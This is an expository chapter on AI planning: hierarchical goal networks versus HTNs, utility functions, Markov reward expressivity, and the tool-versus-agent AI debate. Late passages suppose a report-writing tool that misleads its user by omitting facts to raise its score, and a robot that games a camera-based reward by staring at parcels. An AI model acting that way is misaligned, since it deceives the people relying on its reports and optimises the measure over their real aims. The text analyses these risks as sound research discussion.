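The main example is a logistics problem with trucks inside cities and aeroplanes between them. To get a package from one city to another, a method gives three subgoals: the package is at an airport in the first city, then at an airport in the second city, then at its destination. A second method, for trips by truck, has four subgoals: a truck is where the package is, the package is in the truck, the truck is at the destination, and the package is at the destination. A third method does the same for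 aeroplanes.

Their planner, GNP, keeps the goals on a stack. If the top goal is already true, GNP removes it. Otherwise it chooses an action or a method that serves that goal. If it chooses an action, it updates the predicted state. If it chooses a method, it puts the method's subgoals on the stack above the original goal. After dealing with the subgoals, it tests whether the original goal holds. In the courier example, it would find that the robot was at G instead of S and search for a way back.

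GNP adds an action to the plan only if its preconditions hold, and it finishes only when the goal holds. Shivashankar and colleagues prove from this that any plan it returns also solves the ordinary planning problem, whatever methods it used. A bad method can waste time or keep GNP from finding a solution, but it can't make GNP return a plan that doesn't reach the goal. They also prove that for any given domain, some set of methods allows every solution. The set they construct has exponentially many methods and would be useless in practice, so whoever writes a practical set still has to show that it covers the problems GNP will be given.

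The HGN version of the logistics problem needed only three methods, compared with ten in the HTN version that SHOP2 used in the 2002 competition. Some of the HTN methods only cover the case where a package is already in place and nothing needs to be done. In an HGN, the goal test covers this case.

Shivashankar and colleagues then compared GNP with SHOP2 on three kinds of problem. They also ran GNP with a heuristic that ignores which facts actions delete, much like the delete relaxation described earlier.

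On logistics problems with 15 to 60 packages, GNP was slightly faster than SHOP2 and found slightly shorter plans. The heuristic made GNP much slower, and it shortened the plans only a little because the three methods already guided the search well.

In the second kind of problem, the planner had to build a string between a given first and last character without repeating any, and only certain characters could follow each other. GNP and SHOP2 did about equally well, but only if SHOP2's three methods were in the best order. SHOP2 tries its methods in the order they appear in the file, and shuffling them made it much slower and its plans worse. GNP had only one method, so method order didn't affect it. With the heuristic, GNP found much shorter plans but took the longest of all.

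In the third kind of problem, the characters were divided into three sets. The first set had a single link to the second and a single link to the third. The target could be in either the second or the third set, so a planner that entered the wrong one could search there for a long time. SHOP2 and GNP without the heuristic exceeded the 45-minute limit on all but the smallest problems, while GNP with the heuristic solved every problem.

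These results show that a heuristic can make up for methods that contain little knowledge. They don't show how often real problems resemble either character problem, because the researchers designed both to find out when a heuristic helps. Heuristics are easy to use with a goal network because they need a goal to measure the distance to. HTN planners need a workaround, such as the one by Sohrabi and colleagues, whose program extracted some of the effects of recursive tasks and used them to estimate how good the finished plan might be.

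The thesis *Hierarchical Goal Networks* reports that two later planners of this type, GDP and GoDeL, outperformed both SHOP and SHOP2. But *Hierarchical Problem Networks for Knowledge-Based Planning* (Langley and Shrobe, 2021) points out that HGNs cannot encode arbitrary procedures as HTNs can. Neither HTNs nor HGNs can give a general procedure for goals that interfere with each other, such as building a tower of any height. The domain author must write a separate method for each height or leave the order of the blocks to search.

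Langley and Shrobe's methods therefore have conditions that refer to all the unmet goals at once. The method for putting one block on another does not apply while the lower block still has to move. Suppose the goal in the earlier problem, with red on green and green on blue, also includes blue on the table. Red cannot go onto green yet, because green still has to move, and green cannot go onto blue until blue is on the table. The conditions allow only the shortest solution, which moves blue, then green, then red.

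With methods like these, their planner solved all 40 test problems in three domains without undoing a choice. The problems were small, with plans of 4 to 18 steps. The planner behaves like a fixed procedure if its methods contain the right conditions, and otherwise falls back on search.

### What HTNs can express that goals cannot

Erol and colleagues proved that HTNs can represent problems that goal-based planners cannot. Some planning researchers had regarded HTNs as only a way to make planning faster. The proof first shows that an HTN can represent any planning problem in the Strips format. The HTN needs one task and, for every action, a method that means "do this action, then perform the task again". One more method lets the planner stop, and a constraint requires the goal to hold at the end. The HTN then has exactly the same solutions as the original problem.

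The translation does not work in the other direction. Suppose the courier robot has to sound its horn any number of times, then flash its lights the same number of times. An HTN can describe this task with two methods: "sound the horn, perform this task again, flash the lights" and "do nothing". A Strips problem has a fixed, finite set of facts, so it can represent counts only up to some limit. Erol and colleagues concluded that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than Strips, meaning it can represent every set of plans that Strips can, and others that Strips cannot.

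*Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016) gives simpler examples. In Strips, no goal can require a robot to ring a doorbell twice. A second ring straight after the first adds and deletes the same facts, so the state does not change, and any goal that holds after two rings already held after one. An HTN method can list the ring action twice. A designer could get round the problem in Strips by replacing the action with a "first ring" and a "second ring", but this amounts to writing the procedure into the list of actions. Strips also can't allow three actions in every order except one, because if the other five orders work, the sixth must work too.

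The extra expressive power makes the worst cases harder. Erol and colleagues worked out how hard it is to tell whether a plan exists. The table gives their results for problems without variables, where every action and task names particular objects.

| What the instructor writes | How hard it is to tell whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Actions in a fixed order | Easy: the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem |
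| Actions in an open order | NP-complete: a given order is quick to check, but finding one may take exponential time |
| At most one task to break down at a time, after all the actions | As hard as ordinary goal-based planning |
| Several tasks to break down, always in a fixed order | At least as hard as goal-based planning, but solvable in exponential time |
| Several tasks to break down, in any order | Undecidable: no program can answer correctly in every case |

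A goal-based planner never needs to pass through the same state twice, since it could cut out the steps in between, so it has only a finite number of plans to consider. An HTN planner can't rule out longer plans in this way, because a task may require returning to the same state any number of times. Whether an HTN plan exists is undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable if no task can lead back to itself, as in a factory that makes components and then assembles them.

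Good methods can still make a particular problem much easier, as they do in the delivery example, even though the most general kind of HTN problem is undecidable.

*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that the question also becomes decidable if the planner can insert actions that no method mentions. The courier stuck at B could then insert a drive to S and use the one-stop method to reach G through A. But the methods would no longer fully control the plan. According to Höller and colleagues, the instructor can still require the robot to ring the bell at least twice, but can't prevent the robot from ringing it more often.

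### Agents that hold both kinds of goal

Software agents that run continuously may have to choose procedures or goals again whenever something changes. Many of them follow the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, things it wants and plans it has committed to. The survey *Planning in BDI agents* recounts that the languages for programming such agents long relied on ready-made plans. A procedural goal only triggers such a plan, while a declarative goal describes a state to bring about.

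Winikoff and colleagues combined declarative and procedural goals in CAN because the languages 3APL and JACK had only procedural goals, while GOAL had declarative goals but did not allow a plan to contain a sequence of actions. This made GOAL's plans little more than reaction tables. A CAN programmer can make an agent more or less persistent by changing the condition under which it gives up on a goal.

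CAN agents can also check whether their goals conflict. Suppose a cat wants to eat and to scratch the table, and there is food both on the table and on a shelf. The cat can do both at once if it goes to the table for food, but not if it goes to the shelf. The goals are compatible and only some of the plans for them conflict, which an agent can discover only if it knows both the goals and the plans.

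Resources need a different check. Suppose an agent has 50 units of energy and is committed to a goal with two subgoals that need 25 units each. It is considering a new goal that needs 20. The new goal fits alongside either subgoal, since 20 + 25 = 45, but all three together need 70. The agent therefore has to add up the needs of all the subgoals before it accepts the new goal.

Winikoff and colleagues turned the rules for running goals into a working prototype, but they only sketched the methods for finding conflicts. Later researchers developed the combination further. *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, by Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, showed how programmers can build declarative goals from patterns of ordinary plans in the existing agent language AgentSpeak. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, by Sardina and Padgham (2007), added a third type of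 goal, the planning goal, for which the agent looks ahead through its library of plans before committing to one.

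## Whether comparing plans requires a utility function

An agent with several plans for the same goal needs to be given a criterion for choosing between them. The instructor can supply as little as a yes-or-no test or as much as a number for every possible outcome. The table starts with the criterion that requires the least information from the instructor.

| Criterion | What the instructor supplies | What it settles for the courier |
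|---|---|---|
| Goal test | The condition "at G" | Accepts S–B–G and S–A–G alike |
| Cost | The minutes each road takes | Ranks S–B–G (5 minutes) ahead of S–A–G (7 minutes) |
| Partial preference | Some comparisons, such as "delivering the parcel is better than not delivering it, if nothing else changes" | Ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others open |
| Complete ranking | An order for all outcomes | Ranks all plans, if each has one certain outcome |
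| Utility function | A number for every outcome, where the gaps between numbers matter | Also ranks plans whose outcomes depend on chance |

A cost lets the planner compare any two plans, as a complete ranking does, but it is much easier to write because the planner can calculate the cost of any route from the times of four roads. Without such a shortcut, if outcomes could have any of ten arrival times, ten battery levels and five degrees of damage, the instructor would have to rank 500 combinations.

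### When a ranking is enough

If every plan has one certain outcome, a ranking of outcomes is also a ranking of plans. A programmer may store the ranking as numbers, but only their order matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choices as scores of 100, 99 and 0. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) calls such numbers a value function and uses "utility function" for numbers that also reflect a person's attitude to risk.

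Risk matters when the courier can't be sure which roads are open. Suppose road B–G is closed one day in ten, and the courier finds out only when it reaches B. The route through B then takes 5 minutes if the road is open and 15 if it is closed, while the route through A always takes 7. The dispatcher prefers 5 minutes to 7 and 7 minutes to 15. This ranking isn't enough to choose a route, because it doesn't include how much the dispatcher minds each delay.

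A utility function fills this gap. Let a 5-minute trip be worth 1, a 15-minute trip 0, and a 7-minute trip some number u in between. Any such u fits the same ranking of the trips. A plan's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For the route through B it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and for the route through A it is u. If every minute of delay matters equally, u is 0.8 and the robot should go through B. If the customer won't notice two extra minutes but will have left after fifteen, u might be 0.95, and the robot should go through A.

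Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe decision-theoretic planning as the search for plans with high expected utility, rather than plans guaranteed to reach a goal. But a planner can compare risky plans in other ways. It could compare their worst outcomes, which requires only a ranking of outcomes. It would then choose A, whose worst outcome is 7 minutes rather than 15, even if the road closed only one day in a million. It could also maximize the chance of meeting a goal such as "at G within 10 minutes", which also favours A. Neither rule can weigh a small chance of a long delay against the certainty of a short one.

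### Goals as preferences

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, ask what can be inferred about a person's preferences from a goal they state. They reject the simple answer that there are only two outcomes, goal met and goal not met, and that the person prefers the first. In their example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. The outcomes in which it has them can differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are, whether the monkey slipped on a peel and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse than many outcomes without them.

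On their own definition, a condition is a goal if, "all else being equal", the person likes an outcome that meets it at least as much as one that doesn't, whatever the rest of the outcome is like. "The parcel is at G" is a goal for the dispatcher if she would always rather have it there than not, given the same travel time, battery charge and damage to the robot. The definition leaves open whether a delivery that wrecks the robot is better than no delivery.

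A condition fails the definition if the preference for it reverses in some circumstances. Wellman and Doyle's example is "I am wearing a raincoat", which a person prefers in the rain and dislikes otherwise. The condition qualifies if it includes the circumstances, as in "I am not out in the rain, or I am wearing a raincoat". Another remedy is to state the more basic goal, "I am dry", which specifies the result instead of a means of achieving it.

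A set of goals ranks one outcome at least as high as another if the first meets every goal that the second meets and everything outside the goals is the same. Suppose the courier's goals are "the parcel is at G" and "the robot is back at S by noon". Meeting both is best and meeting neither is worst, but this rule does not rank a delivery without a punctual return against a punctual return without a delivery.

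The gaps grow quickly as goals are added. Two goals can be met or unmet in four combinations, which make six pairs, and the rule orders five of them. Ten goals have 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs, and the rule orders only 58,025, or about one pair in nine. These counts also assume that nothing else differs. The courier's two routes both reach G, but one takes 5 minutes and the other takes 7. Because travel time is not among the goals, a goal test would treat the routes as equally good, while Wellman and Doyle's rule leaves them unordered until somebody adds a preference about time.

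The definition also casts doubt on the standard technique of splitting a goal into subgoals. Wellman and Doyle prove that the parts of a goal need not be goals themselves. Haddawy and Hanks describe a truck that must be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., where doing only one presumably has little value. A loaded truck without fuel might even be worse than an empty one if the cargo spoils, so a planner that counts "loaded" as progress may leave its owner worse off if the fuelling fails. Wellman and Doyle still consider goals a useful computational shortcut, because they narrow the search and give the planner an easy test for when to stop.

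### Probability of success and expected utility

A planner facing uncertainty could keep its simple goal and choose the plan most likely to achieve it. Haddawy and Hanks found that this gives the same answers as maximizing expected utility only if the utility function has two values, a high one for every history in which the goal holds at the end and a low one for every other history.

One half of the proof is a line of algebra. Let H be the high value, L the low value and p a plan's probability of success. Its expected utility is

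pH + (1 − p)L = L + p(H − L).

Since H is greater than L, expected utility rises with p, so the plan most likely to succeed also has the highest expected utility.

For the other half, it is enough to show that with any third utility value, the two criteria rank some pair of plans in opposite orders. Suppose two successes differ in utility, for example because one is on time and the other is late. Compare a plan that succeeds on time with probability p to a plan that succeeds late with a slightly higher probability, where both otherwise fail in the same way. The late plan is more likely to succeed. But if its advantage in probability is small enough, it doesn't make up for the lower utility of a late success, so the on-time plan has the higher expected utility. The same argument works if two failures differ in utility.

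The gap does not have to be subtle. Let an on-time delivery be worth 1, a late delivery 0.5 and a failed delivery 0.

| Plan | Probability of success | Utility if it succeeds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, which delivers late | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Plan 2, which delivers on time | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

A planner that maximizes the chance of delivery chooses plan 1, although plan 2 has almost twice its expected utility. The two criteria would agree on these plans only if a late delivery were worth more than 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, so the goal alone is good enough for an instructor who hardly minds lateness.

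Wellman and Doyle report that Haddawy and Hanks had used this idea in 1990, when they limited how much utility could vary among the outcomes that meet a goal. Wellman and Doyle object that an instructor with several goals may care about so many other features that their combined effect exceeds any fixed limit. The instructor could also put the deadline in the goal. If the goal is "delivered on time", plan 1 has no chance of success and plan 2 has a chance of 0.8, so the planner chooses correctly, but it then treats a late delivery as no better than a lost parcel.

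### What a planner loses without a goal

Utility functions can express preferences that simple goals can't, but they may give a planner less help in finding a plan. Haddawy and Hanks consider an extreme case in which the planner's only source of information is a black box. The planner can submit two outcomes and learn which is better, but not why. It then has to propose two complete plans, generate every possible outcome of each, submit them for comparison, discard the worse plan and start again with a new one. Finding the best of the million six-step plans in the earlier example would take 999,999 plan comparisons.

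The planner can't do better because a black box that only compares finished plans does not show how to repair the worse one, or whether an unfinished plan is worth continuing. The goal "at G" does provide this information, so a planner can work backwards from it. A cost that adds up along the route is similarly useful, since it let A* rule out every route through A without completing one.

Planning researchers in the 1990s mostly used goals. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of three AI planning conferences from 1992, 1994 and 1996, and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and clearly defined success. Of these, 55 used a simple goal test, and another 8 used goals that Haddawy and Hanks had extended with preferences. Researchers could therefore build planners without a general utility function, but simple goals may not have been enough for the people who might use them.

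Haddawy and Hanks's extended model still gives the planner explicit goals, and adds numbers where the instructor needs them. Each goal has its own utility function, which can allow for lateness or partial success, and a separate function assigns utility to resources such as fuel. In the simplest version, the planner multiplies each utility by a weight and adds the results. The weights express trade-offs, such as how much fuel an on-time delivery is worth.

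In one example, a company wants to deliver as many tomatoes as possible to a warehouse, up to 10 tons an hour, between 8 a.m. and midnight. The manager says that the hour of delivery doesn't matter up to noon, that deliveries after noon lose value steadily until midnight, and that a steady flow all morning is worth as much as the same flow all afternoon and evening. These three statements determine all seventeen hourly weights. The weight is 0.1 for each hour from 8 a.m. to noon, then falls steadily from 12/156 (about 0.077) at 1 p.m. to 1/156 at midnight. The manager has supplied a utility function over a huge number of possible delivery schedules without considering any of them individually.

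The savings depend on the assumption that the value of achieving one goal does not depend on how far the others are achieved. The truck that must be both fuelled and loaded violates this assumption, so the instructor has to treat the two conditions as parts of a single goal. If the assumption holds, a planner can judge unfinished plans again. Haddawy and Hanks report that PYRRHUS, a planner by Mike Williamson and Steve Hanks, calculates the highest utility an unfinished plan could still get from each goal and from resources, and combines these figures into an upper limit for the whole plan. If a finished plan already scores higher, the planner can drop the unfinished one. *Utility-Directed Planning* likewise claims that a planner can find optimal plans for this kind of utility function with the help of classical techniques, such as working backwards from the goal.

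### Utility functions that nobody wrote

Even if nobody writes a utility function, one may still describe what an instructor wants. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that starts with a person's preferences between gambles and derives a utility function from them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the theorem to gambles over histories. It requires four conditions, known as axioms:

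- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: a person who prefers X to Y still prefers X if a coin toss, with the same coin in both cases, might replace either of them with Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

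A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles exactly as the person does. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Continuity allows the numbers to be derived from preferences. If the dispatcher is indifferent between a certain 7-minute trip and a gamble with an 80% chance of 5 minutes and a 20% chance of 15, her utility for 7 minutes is 0.8 on the earlier scale, even if she has never thought of a number. The theorem guarantees that the function exists, but for a planner to use it, somebody would have to write it down or the planner would have to work it out from her choices.

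The guarantee also fails if her preferences break an axiom. She may have no view on whether a dented parcel that arrives on time is better than an intact one that arrives late, which breaks completeness. Having no view is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the intact parcel once it came a minute sooner, but without a view she may still be undecided.

Some ordinary instructions also break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this for objectives that maximize one average while keeping another within a limit. For example, the dispatcher might want deliveries to be as fast as possible while using no more than 10 units of charge on average.

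| Option | Average time | Average charge | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trip | 5 minutes | 12 units | No |
| Moderate trip | 7 minutes | 8 units | Yes |
| Half fast trips, half slow trips | 7.5 minutes | 8 units | Yes |
| Half moderate trips, half slow trips | 8.5 minutes | 6 units | Yes |

A slow trip takes 10 minutes and uses 4 units. Between the fast and moderate trips, the dispatcher must choose the moderate one because the fast one exceeds the limit. If she mixes each equally with slow trips, both mixtures are within the limit, and she chooses the one with fast trips. Her preference reverses even though she added slow trips to both options in the same proportion, which violates independence. These choices don't maximize the expected value of any utility function over single trips, but a planner could easily follow the instruction by comparing the averages directly.

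### Writing a procedure as a utility function

The theorem puts no limit on what a utility function may reward, so a programmer can turn any procedure into one. For "S to B, then B to G", the function gives 1 to the history in which the robot takes those two steps and 0 to every other history. A robot that maximizes this function follows the procedure. A programmer can do the same for a robot that drives back and forth between S and A until its battery is empty, by giving 1 to that history and 0 to every other.

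Rohin Shah used this fact against the argument that a sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals because it will make coherent choices, and coherent choices maximize a utility function. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reply, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximizing some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the same point, since any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

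The bare statement "this robot maximizes a utility function" is likewise compatible with everything the robot might do, so it predicts nothing. To predict the robot's behavior, one also needs to know which function it maximizes. For example, two robots both drive S–B–G while the roads are open. One has a function that gives 1 to any history that ends at G, and the other has the function that gives 1 only to the two prescribed steps. When road B–G closes, the first robot's function still gives 1 to the detour through A. The second robot's function gives 0 to every history that remains possible, so the detour scores no higher than standing still. Two robots that both maximize utility can therefore differ in exactly the way a robot with a goal differs from a robot with a procedure.

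A utility function that gives 1 to the right steps can't help a planner find them, because whoever writes the function must already know those steps. The same applies if an instructor lists several approved plans and scores everything else 0. A plan that only looks good can't get a high score, because scoring involves no estimates, but the planner also can't return a plan that the instructor was unable to write. A utility function helps the search only if a person can state it without already knowing the plan, as with "1 if the parcel is at G, minus a little for every minute".

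Shah's critics mostly do not dispute his logic. The *Comment* calls his argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) argues against him, and defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Claiming that there is a force towards such behaviour is weaker than claiming that coherence logically implies it. One plausible source of the force is the way people score AI systems. If a company keeps whichever delivery robots bring the most parcels to G, it will discard robots that drive back and forth, even though their behaviour is perfectly coherent. But that conclusion depends on what the company chose to measure and does not follow from the four axioms alone.

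### Rewards that depend only on the present

Rewarding a whole history has a practical drawback, because somebody or something has to remember the history. This matters most in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numbers called rewards that it receives as it acts. Bowling and colleagues show that a designer can convert any utility function over histories into rewards by making the reward for each step equal to the resulting change in utility. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating a reward may require a complete record of what the system has done.

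Researchers therefore usually let the reward depend only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. They call this a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. In the simplest version, a designer picks a set of acceptable policies. A policy assigns an action to every state, as the courier's reaction table did. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the maximum and every other policy earns less.

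They proved that for some tasks no Markov reward can do this. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the system must choose a different action in each state. Suppose the courier robot patrols between S and A, and at each end it can sound its horn or flash its lights. The instructor wants a different signal at each end and doesn't mind which goes where. Let hS and fS be the rewards for sounding the horn and flashing the lights at S, and hA and fA the corresponding rewards at A.

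| Policy | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Horn at S, lights at A | hS + fA | Yes |
| Lights at S, horn at A | fS + hA | Yes |
| Horn at both | hS + hA | No |
| Lights at both | fS + fA | No |

The two acceptable policies together earn hS + fA + fS + hA, and the two unacceptable policies together earn the same sum. So no choice of rewards can make both unacceptable policies earn less than the acceptable ones. If the acceptable policies each earn the maximum, the unacceptable ones must earn it too. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, because it shrinks the rewards at A by the same factor for all four policies.

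Abel and colleagues give a second example, in which a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it is. A person can state this requirement in one sentence, and a program can meet it by remembering the robot's first move and repeating it. But if the state contains only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than every other policy.

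Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually for an environment with four states and three actions, and tested whether a reward could express each set. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets were inexpressible. Rewards could express a smaller proportion of the sets when the acceptable policies were less alike. Their algorithm is efficient and returns a suitable reward whenever one exists.

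The algorithm needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A designer who writes a reward for today's road map may therefore need a different one when the map changes, even if the task stays the same.

Abel and colleagues also compared a reward built from acceptable policies with an ordinary reward for reaching a goal. They tested both on a learning program in a small grid, where its moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. The ordinary reward gave +1 for reaching a flag and −1 for entering a fire. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious, choosing a safe move next to the fire and relying on a slip to make progress. Over 50 runs, the program quickly learned an acceptable policy from the reward built for that purpose, but with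 the ordinary reward it settled on policies that differed slightly from the acceptable ones. Abel and colleagues attribute the fast learning to the amount of knowledge in the set of acceptable policies. That knowledge included how to behave near the fire, which the person who chose the policies had already decided.

Bowling and colleagues identify a fifth axiom as the exact condition that separates Markov rewards from rewards based on the whole history. Under this axiom, past events may change how much the difference between two continuations matters, but not which one is better. The patrol breaks the axiom because the instructor wants the robot to use its lights at A if it sounded its horn at S, and its horn at A if it flashed its lights at S. Bowling and colleagues note that a follow-up by Abel's group resolved the two-state example by building a richer state. For the patrol, the state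 could include the last signal, and the designer could then give a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses the other one.

A designer can also keep the state as it is and use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterized by some combination of several Markov rewards. The patrol robot would need only two rewards, one counting horn signals and the other counting flashes, and a rule that accepts a round if each count is at least one. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra range requires violating at least one of their axioms, so the result may no longer match maximizing any single expected utility.

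## Planning when the criterion is not fixed in advance

A delivery company can write one criterion for its courier robot and use it for years, but a route-finding app needs a new criterion for each request, because users have different destinations and some want to avoid toll roads. In 2011 and 2012, people concerned about the risks of advanced AI argued over whether a far more capable planner could work like such an app or would need a lasting utility function of its own.

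### The tool AI dispute

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, which worked on risks from AI. He thought it had neglected the difference between an AI that acts (an "agent") and one that only gives advice (a "tool"). His argument, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one, which the user can follow, adjust or ignore. According to Karnofsky, Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. He conceded that one could fit a utility function to its actions, as to any behaviour.

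Karnofsky had already outlined a much more general tool of this kind in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Their correspondence (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) includes his pseudocode, a sketch of a program in which some parts only name things that nobody has built yet.

| Step | What Karnofsky assumed | Courier example |
|---|---|---|
| Build a utility function from the user's request | A human-quality understanding of what the speaker wants | "Fastest way to G" becomes "minus one point per minute" |
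| Predict the outcome of one possible action | Human-quality prediction on better hardware, from a fixed set of data | S–A–G arrives after 7 minutes |
| Score that outcome | The utility function from the first step | S–A–G gets −7 |
| Keep the action if it beats the best so far, and repeat for every possible action | A fixed list of actions | S–B–G gets −5 and replaces S–A–G |
| Report the best action | A display like that of Google Maps | The user sees S–B–G and its travel time |

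The program in the sketch builds its "utility_function" for one request and doesn't use it after the report. If the next user wants to go to A, the program builds another. The function is therefore consistent with Karnofsky's claim about Google Maps, which was that nothing in the program acts to raise the score in the real world. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, but the tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from this final step, they can choose whether the program summarizes or acts.

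Tallinn answered that this choice would be easy to reverse. Somebody could add a main loop that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and carries out whatever it returns. In his example, the loop queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop was probably, though not definitely, trivial. He thought the tool would be dangerous if its user was greedy or malicious, but safe if the user had good intentions and let other people act as a check. Tallinn also suspected that a tool might have implicit goals. For example, a question-answering program may in effect maximize the probability that its answers are true.

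In 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied to Karnofsky's criticism. He pointed out that the sketch leaves four components unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan, and explaining it. Karnofsky had thought only the prediction function needed to exceed what people and computers could already do.

The sketch handles planning by looping over every possible action, which is infeasible for most problems. Yudkowsky noted that a real route planner would use something like A* instead. For harder problems, a planner can't realistically find the best plan. The plan it returns then depends on both the utility function and which plans its search method can easily generate, so a user who gets a bad plan can't tell from the utility function alone what went wrong.

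Explaining a plan can be just as hard. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no player could read. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a medicine when people can't check what protein the sequence would produce. If the planner is required to return only plans that people can understand, somebody still has to define "understand" precisely enough for a program.

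Language models can now do part of each of the four jobs, so the components look less mysterious than they did in 2012. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to Karnofsky's inference from Google Maps. Route planning has a short list of actions, a simple criterion for comparing routes, and results anyone can read. None of these is guaranteed for a general planner.

### The criterion for a good report

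In *Tools versus agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. The tool would offer plans made up of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, rather than a clear choice between "cure all diseases" and "kill all humans". People would have to judge each plan by the tool's summary of it, so the tool would need a criterion for good summaries.

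This criterion is difficult to write. If a good summary is one that people in the future would agree was good, a plan that changes people's minds until they agree would score well, whatever else it did to them. In Armstrong's view, the criterion for summaries replaces the utility function that an agent would have needed, and an error in it is just as serious. People also can't choose the criterion by picking the best of some sample summaries, because they don't know the plans that the samples summarize. They could practise on small problems or check a few summaries in detail, but Armstrong considered this weak protection for plans that affect everybody.

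One commenter objected that Armstrong assumes the tool's reasoning is hidden, whereas Karnofsky had imagined a tool whose reasoning people could inspect. Other commenters asked what the tool is choosing. It could score plans by what would happen if somebody followed them and report the scores, or it could score its own reports by what would happen after it issued them.

For example, suppose the courier's dispatcher dislikes the route through B because of a nasty junction. A program that scores routes by travel time reports S–B–G at 5 minutes, mentions the junction, and lists S–A–G at 7 minutes as an alternative. She picks S–A–G. A program that scores its reports by the travel time of the route she picks would score better by leaving out the junction, because she would then pick S–B–G and save two minutes. Both programs use travel time as their criterion and neither drives the robot, but only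 the second can improve its score by misleading her.

Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest against a tool that scores its reports by their effects on people. Karnofsky's tool scores only the actions, but he says almost nothing about its report function. A designer who wanted helpful reports might well score them by how people respond.

### Three claims about criteria

People in this dispute treat three separate claims as one: that search needs a criterion, that the criterion must last from one request to the next, and that a person must write it.

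A planner can't accept one plan and reject another without some criterion. Karnofsky's sketch and Google Maps both have one. Karnofsky quotes an earlier remark by Yudkowsky that even an AI which only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, for instance what knowledge to gather. This is a good argument that the parts of a complex search need criteria too, but it doesn't show that any of these criteria must persist after the question is answered.

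A planner does not need a lasting criterion, as route finders show. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* asks what distinguishes a tool ordered to optimize a utility function from an agent programmed with the same function. The two may not differ during a single search, but afterwards the tool waits for a new order, while the agent still has its function and may keep acting on it. A commenter on Armstrong's essay describes an intermediate case, a program that gets a mathematical statement and tries to prove or disprove it as fast as possible. The program has a utility function for each problem, and its operators restore it to its original state before the next one.

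This matters for predictions about advanced AI, many of which assume a system with one lasting utility function. Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligent systems have typically assumed a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. A planner's ability to search doesn't by itself justify that assumption.

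A planning program can work without being given a finished rule for scoring outcomes. It can learn a criterion from examples, infer a goal from what a person does, or compare predicted results with a picture of the desired result. People still supply the examples, behavior or picture.

### Criteria learned from examples

Writing a criterion by hand is easiest in games. The rules of chess define a win, and the set of possible positions never changes. For the real world, the designer must also decide what the criterion takes as input. Suppose a designer wants a robot to maximize the number of parcels on customers' doorsteps. If the score depends on what the robot's camera sees, it drops whenever the robot turns away from a delivered parcel, so the robot scores highest by standing still and looking at parcels. If the score depends on the robot's world model, the designer must know how the model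 represents a parcel. A robot that keeps learning may later represent parcels differently, and the original criterion will then count the wrong thing.

A learned criterion avoids some of this work. People score a set of examples, and a program finds a rule that reproduces those scores and can score new plans. For instance, the courier's dispatcher scores three deliveries.

| Travel time | Dents in the parcel | Her score |
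|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 | 7.5 |
| 7 minutes | 0 | 6.5 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 4.5 |

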